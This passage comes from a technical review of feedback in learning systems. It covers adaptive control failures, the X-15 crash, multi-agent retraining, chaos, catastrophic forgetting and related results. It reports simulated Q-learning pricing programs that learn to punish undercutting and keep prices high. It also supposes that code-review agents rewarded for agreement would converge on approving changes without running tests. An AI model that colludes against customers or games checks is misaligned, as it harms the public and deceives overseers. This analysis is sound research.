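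A frozen estimate has no such limit on its error. Even if it starts out exactly right, its expected squared error grows by 0.01 per round, and after about 100 rounds it does worse than repeating the latest observation. Averaging all past data helps only partly. It damped the alternating loop in the previous section, but here the old data make the estimate lag behind the drifting value, and its expected squared error reaches about 3.3 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 10 for the frozen estimate.

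A learner that tracks a moving target also does worse than simple averaging if the target stops. With η kept at 0.1, it would still have an error of 0.053 because it would keep reacting to noise, while the average of all observations made after the target stopped would get steadily closer to the true value.

### Regret against a moving target

When the world drifts, every fixed model may be poor, so a learner can have low regret against the best of them and still perform poorly. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with a sequence of models that can change every round. Its bounds depend on the path length P, the sum of the distances between consecutive models in that sequence.

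For online gradient descent with a convex loss, the bound comes from following the squared distance between the learner and the comparison model. Suppose the learner's loss is higher by some amount in one round. A step of size η against the slope then reduces the squared distance by at least 2η times that amount, less η²G², where G is the steepest slope of the loss. When the comparison model moves, the squared distance can increase again, by at most 2D times the length of the move, where D is the width of the region that contains all the models. Since the squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero, the average regret over T rounds is at most

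(D² + 2DP)/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Like the approximate tracking error, this bound has one term that falls as η grows and one that rises. With D = G = 1 and the best η, the bound becomes √((1 + 2P)/T). Over 10,000 rounds, it is 0.01 if the comparison model stays still and about 0.10 if it moves a total distance of 50. Over a million rounds, the second figure falls to 0.01 if the total distance is still 50, but stays at about 0.10 if the comparison model keeps moving at the same pace, so that P reaches 5,000.

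The regret per round therefore approaches zero only if the total drift grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The random target above doesn't meet this condition. If its steps are normally distributed, it keeps moving by about 0.08 per round on average. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) contrasts path-length bounds, such as Hall and Willett's, with the "variation budget" of Besbes and colleagues, which caps the total change in the data. Neither approach models drift that the learner causes.

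Zaichyk's own theorem includes that drift. After T rounds, the gap between a model's measured performance so far and its performance on the next round's distribution is at most of order 1/√T + C/T. Here C is the total movement of the data distribution, whether it comes from outside or from the learner's actions. More data shrink the first term, but the second shrinks only if the average movement per round falls. A learner that adapts to short-lived fluctuations can keep C growing.

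### When the plant differs from its model

Control engineers met these problems decades earlier in controllers that adjust their own parameters during operation. Engineers call the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, the plant. MIT's Active Adaptive Control Laboratory (2023) distinguishes the performance error, which engineers can measure and want to reduce, from the parameter error, which they don't know. A controller can have a small performance error while its parameters move to dangerous values.

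By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable from any starting point. The proofs assumed a known upper limit on the plant's complexity. In the 1980s Rohrs and colleagues objected that real plants have no such limit, because they always contain small delays and fast motions that the model leaves out, called unmodelled dynamics. Real plants are also subject to disturbances that nobody can measure. In their simulations, controllers with stability proofs became unstable when unmodelled dynamics and such disturbances were present.

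A simplified plant illustrates the mechanism. Its output x should be zero, and in the model x changes at a rate of −kx, where k is the controller's gain, or how strongly it reacts. In this model, every positive k brings x back to zero, and a larger k does so faster. A natural adaptive rule therefore raises k at a rate proportional to x² and holds it constant once x reaches zero.

Now suppose the real plant responds with a delay of 0.1 seconds. Delayed feedback of this kind is stable only if k times the delay is below π/2, so k must stay below about 15.7. But small disturbances keep x from settling at zero, and since x² is never negative, k can only rise. Nothing looks wrong for a long time, but once k passes 15.7, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the swing it should have reduced. The swings grow, which makes x² larger and raises k faster.

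Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the Rohrs counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. The attempt did not succeed. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that a projection algorithm, which keeps the parameters inside a preset region, keeps the whole system bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the one in the counterexample. In the example above, projection could cap k at 10. But to choose that cap, an engineer has to know that the delay is below about 0.157 seconds, and the proof covers only plants modelled with a single variable.

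### Parameters that wander and then burst

In 1985 Anderson explained bursting, a different failure in which an adaptive system runs smoothly for a long time, suddenly becomes erratic and then calms down again. It happens when the data contain too little information to determine the parameters.

Suppose a plant's output is 2u + 1, where u is the control input. The controller doesn't know 2 and 1, so it estimates them as b and c. If the desired output is always 3, u stays at 1, and the data establish only that b + c = 3. The estimates b = 0.1 and c = 2.9 fit as well as the true values. Small disturbances make the controller vary u slightly, but because these variations are responses to the disturbances, they can give misleading evidence about b. The estimates can drift a long way while the output stays close to 3.

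Then the operator asks for an output of 4. With b = 0.1 and c = 2.9, the controller calculates u = (4 − 2.9)/0.1 = 11, and the actual output jumps to 23. This burst gives the controller the information it lacked, because only b = 2 and c = 1 fit both observations. The controller recovers, but once the output is steady again, the estimates can start to wander again. In a plant with feedback over time, the parameters can also wander into an unstable region and start a burst without any new command.

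Better tuning may not solve the problem. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) derived a lower bound on the worst-case error that applies to a wide class of estimation algorithms whenever the input varies too little and perturbations are present.

### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is persistent excitation, which means continuing to vary the input enough to estimate every parameter from the data for as long as learning continues. If u alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 observations are enough to estimate b with a standard error of 0.1. The drawback is that the output swings by 0.2 on either side of its target.

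A dead zone suspends learning while the error is small enough to be noise. In the delayed plant, k would stop rising once disturbances were the only remaining source of error. The engineer needs an upper bound on the size of the disturbances, and if that bound is too high, real errors go uncorrected.

Leakage steadily pulls the parameters towards a preset value, much like the penalty in Hardt's retraining rule. It stops the gain from rising forever, but it can also cause bursts. If a plant is unstable without control, the gain may decay during a calm period until it is too weak to stabilize the plant. The output then grows, and only this growth raises the gain again. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* cites a study of bursting in simple feedback systems with leakage.

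Finally, the controller can adapt more slowly than the plant responds, which engineers call separation of time scales. The plant then has time to settle after each parameter change, so the data reflect the current parameters rather than earlier ones. But the controller must also adapt fast enough to keep up with outside drift. It can do both only if the world drifts much more slowly than the plant responds.

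### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at very high altitude, so no single controller gain suited a whole flight. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small.

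For flights out of the atmosphere, the report rated this aircraft above the two with conventional controllers. But the adaptation also left the pilots with less information. They usually didn't notice electronic failures, partly because the gain compensated for them, and they lost familiar cues such as the change in the aircraft's balance when the landing gear came down.

The method also relied on detecting a small oscillation, which wasn't always possible. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had become too dense for it. Large commands could also hide the oscillation by saturating the electronics. The gain then rose past the critical value until the actuators reached their maximum speed, and the oscillation then sustained itself. On two flights this briefly left the pilot without roll control.

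*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the fatal flight on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported warning lights and later the loss of two dampers, while ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft turned away from its flight path, entered a spin, and came out of it upside down in a dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

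Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation, but they also trace the accident to decisions by management and ground control. They note that management had not required environmental testing of the experiment, and that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission. They also conclude that disengaging the MH-96 when Adams switched to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. In NASA's earlier account, the controller's role was slightly different. Saturation left the aircraft without effective damping, so the violent motion after the spin continued until it exceeded the structural limits. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace flight accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

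In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 could not recover the aircraft, but a modern adaptive controller designed to account for saturation could. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers. The simulation can't support that conclusion, because they had no flight data from the crash, they chose the size of the fault themselves, and their simulated aircraft never left its spin under the MH-96, although the real one did.

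### A neural network in a control loop

The plants in these examples have only a few adjustable parameters. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) tested a small neural network on a simulated Duffing oscillator, a system whose stiffness changes with the size of the movement. The oscillator represented one joint of an exoskeleton. At each step, its position x becomes 1.05x + 0.15x³ plus the control input and noise, so small errors grow without control.

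A conventional fixed controller ran throughout, and the network added a correction to it. The network first learned from 150 samples of a gentle motion with an amplitude of 0.3. At that amplitude the cubic term is about 0.004, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.025. Lippi then switched to a larger motion, in which the cubic term matters, and either froze the network or let it keep learning.

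With the frozen network, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The following averages cover the other 36 runs.

| Set-up | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Fixed controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a frozen network | 0.122 |
| With online learning at a moderate rate | 0.0044 |
| With online learning at a very low rate | 0.710 |
| With online learning at a high rate and no limit on the gradient | 19.3 |

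Learning either too slowly or too fast did worse than not learning at all, which fits the tracking trade-off. The fastest learner's error corresponds to a typical deviation of 4.4 radians, in a joint with stops at 5 radians. But this set-up changed both the learning rate and the limit on the gradient, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the failure. The slowest learner's results had a very large variance, which suggests that a few bad runs dominate the average.

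Lippi attributes the frozen network's failure to the way deployment changes the states the network encounters. The experiment can't rule out a simpler cause, because the operator also gave the network a larger motion than any in its training data. Testing a frozen network trained on large motions would have helped separate the two explanations. The advantage of online learning also wasn't specific to neural networks. In a separate comparison, a classical adaptive controller had an error of 0.0062, close to the online network's 0.0044.

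The paper proves that learning converges if the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the greatest curvature of the loss and the plant settles quickly for every fixed setting of the network. For the simple tracker, with a loss of half the squared error, the curvature is 1, which gives the earlier limit of η = 2. Lippi thinks finding this curvature during operation takes too much computation, even for such a small system, and used the limit on the gradient as a substitute. The experiment supports that substitute in one simulated joint but doesn't test whether the theorem's conditions hold.

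### What carries over to large networks

The trade-off between noise and lag applies to a model of any size. So does one of Anderson's lessons, that a model of a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A change to the controller that looks like an improvement under the model may therefore cause instability. This is close to the problem of performativity.

Bursting may take a different form in large networks. These have far more parameters than their recent data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit current traffic equally well. If CodeBot rarely receives a certain kind of harmful request, updates on everyday work could change how it responds to such requests without affecting its usual scores. The change would become visible only when the requests arrived. Although this is an analogy rather than a documented case, it is a reason to keep testing a system on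 inputs that its users seldom send. Replaying old examples during training serves a similar purpose, and Lippi suggests it for plants that switch abruptly between different kinds of motion.

The guarantees are harder to transfer. Projection requires a known safe region of parameters, and nobody can define one for a language model's weights. A dead zone requires a bound on the noise. Classical stability proofs usually assume that the model is linear in its unknown parameters, which deep networks are not. An operator also cannot vary the inputs enough to determine billions of weights, but may only need to determine the system's behaviour on the inputs that matter.

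Separating time scales is sound advice for any feedback loop, but it requires knowing how long the controlled system takes to respond. An engineer can push a mechanical joint and measure its response time in a fraction of a second. Listeners may take years to adjust to a music recommender, and if its operator waited for their tastes to settle before each update, the model would go years without correcting for outside drift.

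## Theory and simulation: many learners that affect one another

Learners in a shared environment change one another's data as well as their own. A learner that settles when alone may therefore fail to settle in a group, even with the same update rule.

### Five firms and one bridge

Suppose five firms run navigation apps, and each forecasts how many minutes it takes to cross the same bridge. A higher forecast sends some drivers another way, so each extra minute in one firm's forecast shortens the actual crossing by 0.3 minutes. If every forecast were zero, the crossing would take 100 minutes. Each firm retrains by setting its forecast to the latest crossing time.

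If only one firm operates, its new forecast is 100 minutes minus 0.3 times the old one. Retraining leaves a forecast of 76.9 minutes unchanged and multiplies any other forecast's distance from 76.9 by −0.3. An error of 10 minutes becomes 3 minutes in the opposite direction, then 0.9 minutes in the original direction, and soon becomes negligible.

When five firms make the same forecast, each new forecast is 100 minutes minus 1.5 times the old one. A forecast of 40 minutes stays the same after retraining, but each retraining now multiplies any difference from 40 by −1.5. If all five firms start at 41, their next forecasts are 38.5, 42.25 and 36.6. After nine retrainings they forecast 1.6 minutes, and after ten they forecast 97.7. Each firm would have passed a stability test that left out the other four.

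The firms can calm the group by moving only a fraction η of the way towards the latest crossing time. Let λ be one firm's influence, here 0.3, and L the total influence of all firms. Each update then multiplies a shared error by

1 − η(1 + L).

| Firms | Total influence L | Factor with full retraining | Factor with η = 0.5 | η must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 1.54 |
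| 3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 6.0 | −6.0 | −2.5 | 0.29 |

With η = 0.5, five firms settle quickly but twenty do not. A firm therefore can't choose a safe learning rate by considering only its own influence, and a safe rate may become unsafe when competitors enter the market.

Comparing the firms' forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they can agree almost perfectly while their common error grows. All the firms move their forecasts towards the same crossing time, so each update shrinks the difference between any two forecasts by a factor of 1 − η.

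Smaller steps help here because a longer forecast shortens the crossing. If each extra minute of forecast instead lengthened the crossing by 0.3 minutes, the factor would be 1 − η(1 − L), which is 1 + 0.5η for five firms. This is above 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps would only slow the divergence.

Stability also depends on when the firms update. Suppose the five firms return to full retraining but take turns, and the traffic adjusts after each update. Starting from 41 minutes, the largest error is 1.5 minutes in the first cycle of five updates, 0.58 in the second and 0.19 in the third. Taking turns works for any number of firms in this example, as long as each firm's influence is below 1. But competitors have to coordinate their release dates, and each firm waits longer between updates as the group grows.

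### Conditions for a stable equilibrium

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the single-learner theory to groups of learners that affect one another. Each learner may see different data, and that data may depend on everyone's models. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no learner could fit its current data better by changing its own model.

For each learner i, their condition uses the same three quantities as the single-learner theorem: the sensitivity εᵢ of its data, the smoothness βᵢ of its loss and the curvature γᵢ. The sensitivity now measures how far learner i's data move when all the models move together. If

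ρ = √(Σ(βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)²)

is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and simultaneous retraining shrinks the distance to it by at least the factor ρ each time.

For N navigation firms, ρ is 0.3N. If every firm raises its forecast by one minute, the vector of forecasts moves a distance of √N and the crossing time moves by 0.3N minutes, so each firm's sensitivity is 0.3N/√N = 0.3√N. Combining N such terms gives 0.3N. The theorem therefore covers three firms (ρ = 0.9) but not four (ρ = 1.2), and four firms do diverge in this example.

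Narang and colleagues also analyse learners that take small gradient steps based on samples, and this theorem again requires ρ below 1. The five firms with η = 0.5 settle even though their ρ is 1.5. This can happen because ρ measures the strength of the feedback but not its direction, so the theorem must also cover feedback that reinforces errors, which small steps cannot stabilise.

A stable equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another outcome. Suppose two taxi apps each add a surcharge p to their fares. Each app's demand is 10 minus half its own surcharge plus a quarter of its rival's. Its profit is p times demand, minus p²/2 for lost goodwill. If each app treats the latest demand as fixed whenever it retrains, it sets p equal to that demand, and both surcharges eventually settle at 8.

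In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each app takes into account that its own surcharge reduces its demand.

| Outcome | Surcharge | Profit per app |
|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium from retraining | 8.00 | 32.0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 5.71 | 32.7 |
| Highest joint profit | 6.67 | 33.3 |

In the stable equilibrium, customers pay the most and the apps earn the least. As in the stable coin model, neither app's latest data would show anything to correct. Narang and colleagues say it is an open question how stable and Nash equilibria compare in general with the best outcome for the group.

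### From oscillation to chaos

The errors in the bridge example grow without limit, but many models have parameters that must stay within a fixed range. Growing oscillations can then turn into chaos. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved this for a group of learners that all predict the same outcome. Their motivating example is hedge funds that forecast a price and then move it by trading on their forecasts, where λ represents each fund's capital.

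Each learner predicts the outcome as a weighted average of some features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. As with the bridge, predicting a value lowers the outcome by λ times that value. The learners update by exponentiated gradient descent, a form of the multiplicative-weights method. It multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, which is smaller if increasing that weight would raise the loss, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

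The first theorem assumes that the influences are fixed. If the learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, the learners converge to the stable point from any start that gives every feature some weight. The theorem also requires that the possible resting points are isolated from one another and that the stable point isn't a borderline case. In this model, the stable point also has the lowest total loss.

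The second theorem instead fixes the learning rate and increases the total influence, L. It applies to learners with two features and a common learning rate, provided the features are not too strongly correlated. However small the learning rate, the dynamics become chaotic once L is large enough, whether because a few learners have great influence or because there are many learners.

The theorem uses Li and Yorke's definition of chaos. A process is chaotic if, for some uncountable set of starting points, the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but also repeatedly separate by more than some fixed distance. Two systems that are nearly identical today therefore may not stay that way.

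Under this definition, the starting points that behave chaotically can be a negligible fraction of the total. The proof also covers only learners that start with identical models. These remain identical, so the group acts like one learner with influence L. Piliouras and Yu point out that the result therefore also applies to a single learner with enough influence.

Their simulation follows such a group for 100 rounds. The two features have variances of 3 and 7, and at the stable point the first feature has a weight of 0.7. Near this point, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), which has the same form as the factor for the bridge. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, the factor is −2.15. Starting from 0.2, the weight of the first feature takes the values

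0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59, …

A starting value of 0.201 leads to a tenth value of about 0.58, so the gap between the two paths has grown twelvefold. The prediction error also fluctuates chaotically. In runs with small enough learning rates, the weight settled at 0.7. Both the chaos and the settling persisted when the learners estimated the slope of the loss from small samples.

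### Why learners cycle in a simple game

Conflicting goals can prevent learners from settling even when no learner has much influence. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time.

Let x be the amount by which the first player's probability of heads exceeds 1/2, and y the same for the second player. The first player's expected gain is 4xy and the second player's is −4xy. If both take gradient steps with a learning rate of η, then

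new x = x + 4ηy and new y = y − 4ηx.

Squaring and adding these shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² every round. The players circle the equilibrium and move further away from it, because each is adjusting to an opponent who is also moving. With η = 0.025, a full circle takes about 63 rounds. If the first player starts at 60% heads and the second at 50%, one of them reaches 0% or 100% heads after about 330 rounds. The probabilities can't go beyond these limits, so from then on the players keep circling near them.

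Multiplicative-weights learners behave similarly. If p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is largest at the equilibrium, where both are 50%. Away from the equilibrium, the product falls in every round, so play moves towards near-certain choices. The product stays constant only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and the players then repeat the same loop forever.

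Average play can nevertheless be close to equilibrium. By the regret bound in the previous section, each gradient learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.052 points per round. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the gains cancel and the two regrets add up to twice the sum of the distances of the players' average probabilities of heads from 1/2. Each player's average probability must therefore lie between about 45% and 55%, although on most days the players may be far outside that range. An auditor who saw only yearly averages could conclude that the players had settled.

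This averaging argument requires the players' interests to be directly opposed. For other groups of learners, Farina and Perdomo proved a weaker result, which extends their theorem on stable mixtures. If every learner has no regret, the mixture of all the group's past joint states is stable, regardless of how many learners there are or how strongly they influence the data.

To use this mixture, the learners must all return to their models from the same randomly chosen past date. Suppose two delivery firms alternate between two roads in opposite order, so that they never meet. Neither would gain by always using one road, since it would then meet the other firm half the time. But if each firm picked its own date at random, they would also meet half the time. Competing companies have no obvious way to share a random date.

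Exploration can stop the cycling. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2023) analyses a version of Q-learning in which each agent keeps a score for every action. In each round, the agent moves each score a fraction α of the way towards the action's latest payoff. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where a higher exploration rate T makes the choices more random.

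Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round multiplies the agents' squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − α)² + (α/T)², where α is the learning rate and a higher T means more exploration. With T = 0.2, this factor is 1.06 for α = 0.1 and 0.965 for α = 0.05, so the faster learners spiral outwards and the slower ones settle. With T = 1, both would settle. But a higher T also makes agents choose worse actions more often, even when they have estimated the actions' values correctly. If one of two actions is worth a point more than the other, an agent chooses the worse one 27% of the time with T = 1 and 0.7% of the time with T = 0.2. When these agents settle, they reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which each chooses better actions more often but not always. This approaches a Nash equilibrium only as T approaches zero.

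### How the pattern of links affects stability

In the bridge example, every firm affects every other. Suppose instead that the firms are arranged in a ring and each forecasts the traffic on its own road. That traffic responds only to the forecasts of the firm and its two neighbours, again by −0.3 per unit. The total influence on any road is 0.9, so full retraining settles regardless of the number of firms.

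Earlier studies of learning in games found that Q-learning needs more exploration to converge as the number of agents grows, but they assumed that every agent interacts with every other. In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) studied whether independent learners can converge in large groups when agents interact only with their neighbours. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) gives a level of exploration sufficient for Q-learning to converge to a unique equilibrium in any such network game.

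Hussain and Belardinelli examined typical games rather than worst cases. They drew the payoffs at random and varied the correlation between the payoffs of linked agents from −1, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, to 0, where the payoffs are unrelated. Every agent had the same number of neighbours. Agents with exactly opposed interests needed little exploration to settle, and the amount needed grew as the correlation approached zero.

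Their stability condition depended on the number of neighbours each agent had, not on the total number of agents. An agent's reward is the sum of its payoffs against each neighbour, and the typical size of a sum of unrelated payoffs grows with the square root of their number. In a ring of 100 agents, each agent has two neighbours, so the sum is typically about 1.4 times the size of a single payoff. If all 100 agents are linked to one another, each has 99 neighbours, and the sum is typically about 9.9 times that size. The agents must then explore much more to avoid overreacting to one another.

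The mathematics is exact only for games with infinitely many actions, although simulations of finite games agreed with its predictions. An average over random games is also a poor guide to any particular game, and real markets are not random. The analysis assumes that every player has the same number of neighbours, but real markets often have a few firms with many more links than the rest.

### Learners that share their models

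Cooperating learners can stabilise one another by averaging their parameters. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) studies learners trained to agree on a single model, such as regional mail servers training a common spam filter. Each server's users react only to that server's current filter. In every round, each server averages its parameters with its neighbours' and then takes a gradient step on its own latest data.

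For a single learner with a squared-error loss, the theory guarantees stability if the sensitivity ε is below 1. Li and colleagues proved that a group of learners seeking agreement needs only an average sensitivity below 1 to be stable. They also proved that some groups at or above this limit diverge, so the limit cannot be raised.

An example with two servers shows why. Suppose each server estimates the mean of its own data, which would be 10 without feedback. The first server's users raise that mean by 1.5 for every unit in the server's estimate, and the second server's users raise it by 0.3. If each server learned alone, the first estimate would grow without limit and the second would settle at 14.3. If they share one estimate, the average feedback is 0.9, and the estimate settles at 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

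That agreement is stable but fits neither population. At a common estimate of 100, the first server's data have a mean of 160 and the second's a mean of 40, so the estimate is wrong by 60 for both. Sharing a model helps the first server but makes the estimate worse for the second's users, because the second server would have been accurate alone.

Li and colleagues simulated 25 learners in a ring with the same kind of estimate. The learners converged to the stable estimate when their average sensitivity was 0.9 and diverged when it was 1.01, 1.05 or 1.1. A learner with a sensitivity of 1.01 also diverged when cut off from the others. In a second test, 25 simulated servers trained a spam filter on 4,601 real emails, with users who altered their messages in response to the filter. The servers reached agreement in every setting, but the filter became less accurate as the users became more responsive.

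How quickly learners agree depends on the network's spectral gap, the fraction by which one round of averaging shrinks the most persistent pattern of disagreement. If every learner averages with all the others, the gap is 1 and they agree after one round. In a ring where each learner averages its value with those of its two neighbours, information moves only one position per round. The gap for a ring of 25 is about 0.021, so it takes 33 rounds to halve the disagreement. For a ring of 100, the gap is 0.0013 and halving takes about 530 rounds.

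A sparse network can therefore help competing learners settle but delay agreement between cooperating ones. For the learners studied by Li and colleagues, the delay is temporary if the gradient steps shrink over time. The squared disagreement eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of rounds, while the squared distance to the stable model falls only in proportion to 1/t. In the long run, noise in the data limits accuracy more than the shape of the network. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that all learners update at the same time.

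### Pricing programs that keep prices high

A group of learners can also settle on an outcome that benefits its members at others' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing firms whose pricing programs used Q-learning. The firms sold similar but not identical products and chose from 15 prices. Each program could see the prices from the previous round and learned only from its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

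The pricing programs began by choosing prices almost at random and explored less and less over time. A run ended when neither program's pricing rule had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the main example with two firms, average profits ended 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both gradually returned to the high price. Such a response keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 a day at the high price, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one day. If the rival's response then reduces the undercutting firm's profit to 6 a day for the next five days, that firm gains 5 and loses 20. A program that has met this response often enough will learn not to undercut.

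The Q-learners in the network games above could not use such a threat, because their choices did not depend on what an opponent had just done. Adding one round of memory therefore changes which outcomes can be stable. These markets are stable by any test that checks only whether the programs have stopped changing, but customers pay more than they would under competition.

The main reason for caution is that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of training, which would take centuries at one price a day, and demand in the main simulations stayed the same throughout. Firms could train their programs in a simulator first, but the programs would then face rivals they had not trained with. A later section examines evidence from pricing software at German fuel stations.

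### Conventions among language-model agents

Groups of language models can affect one another without any change to their weights, because each model's answers become part of the others' context. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), with groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from the same list. Both received a reward if their choices matched and a penalty if they did not. Each agent saw only a short record of its own recent rounds and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

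The groups still settled on a single name. They chose some names more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had no initial preference for them. This bias arose from the interaction, so testing one agent at a time would have missed it. The experimenters also added agents that always used a different name. With enough of these agents, the group's established convention was overturned, and the number required varied between models.

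A simple model shows why the change can be abrupt. Suppose all ordinary agents start with name A, and each then chooses whichever name most of its last five partners used. A fixed share of committed agents always uses B. In a large population where 15% are committed, only about 6% of the ordinary agents use B at any time, and A survives. If the committed share is 17%, B keeps spreading until everyone uses it. An observer watching the committed share rise slowly to 15% would have little warning of this switch.

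Language models do not follow such a simple rule, and the threshold depends on how each model weighs its recent experience. The task was also much simpler than most work that agents do, and it rewarded only agreement. Since the names were interchangeable, no convention was worse than another. The same incentive could be harmful among agents that review one another's code. If those agents were rewarded for matching verdicts, approving every change without running the tests would be a stable convention.

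## Experiments: forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

Most models in the preceding theory performed a single task, such as forecasting a crossing time. A neural network stores many abilities in the same weights, so an update that improves one ability can damage others, even when the model has no effect on the data. Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things.

### How new training overwrites old abilities

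Suppose a delivery company's model predicts how many extra minutes a trip takes. It adds w₁ minutes if the trip is in the city centre and w₂ minutes if it is during rush hour. In the first period, every trip is in the centre during rush hour and takes 20 extra minutes. Both weights start at zero and contribute equally to each prediction, so gradient descent raises them together until each is 10.

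In the second period, every trip is in the centre outside the rush hour and takes no extra time. The model initially predicts 10 extra minutes for these trips. Since w₂ does not affect that prediction, gradient descent changes only w₁, which falls to 0. The model now predicts the new trips correctly, but it predicts 10 extra minutes for rush-hour trips that still take 20 extra minutes.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 0 and 20 fit all the trips. But the second period's data contained no information about rush-hour trips, so nothing in the training pushed w₂ upwards.

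The damage also starts slowly. When the first period ended, the loss on rush-hour trips was at its lowest point, where its slope is zero. Lowering w₁ by 1 minute adds only 1 to the squared error on those trips, but lowering it by 10 adds 100. A check after the first few updates could therefore show almost no forgetting.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on sums involving 1 and then on sums involving 2, and it lost most of what it had learned about the first set.

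*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether forgetting is partly a side effect of poor internal representations, rather than an unavoidable result of training on one task after another. The delivery model fits this idea. If it had attributed the whole delay to the rush hour from the start, it would not have needed to change in the second period. But it could not have learned this from the first period's data, because the centre and the rush hour always occurred together.

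Researchers usually measure forgetting with two averages. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) defines average accuracy as the mean score on all tasks after the model has learned the last one, and backward transfer as the mean change in each earlier task's score since the model finished learning it. If a model scores 90% on task A, then learns task B to 88% while A falls to 60%, its average accuracy is 74% and its backward transfer is −30 points. Neither number is enough alone. For example, a model that stopped learning after task A would have a backward transfer of zero, meaning no measured forgetting, even though it never learned task B.

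### Three families of remedy

The first remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new data. In the delivery example, training on both kinds of trip moves the weights directly to 0 and 20.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four simulated parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 training steps for each. Agents trained with two of the learning methods, PPO and Drama, lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking when the task changed to diagonal parking. A third method, SAC, trains agents on samples from a buffer of past experience. Those agents kept their earlier skills as long as the buffer held enough examples of them. A buffer of a million steps, for instance, would contain nothing from the first task by the end of the third.

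Keeping everything avoids this limit, but the store grows. *FreeMOCA* (2026) compares methods for recognising malicious software over ten tasks. The replay buffer of one method, MalCL, grew from 21 MB to 189 MB, on top of more than 200 MB for saved networks. Those amounts are small for a data centre, but a language model's old data may be enormous, private or unavailable to the company fine-tuning the model. Replay can also preserve what the model should forget. If CodeBot replays old repositories after developers have retired a library function, it will keep learning to suggest that function.

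A penalty on change avoids storing examples. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It minimises

new-task loss + (s/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, s is the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The estimate, called the Fisher information, is the average squared slope of the log-probability that the model gives an outcome. A weight that hardly affected the old predictions has a small Fᵢ and remains free to change.

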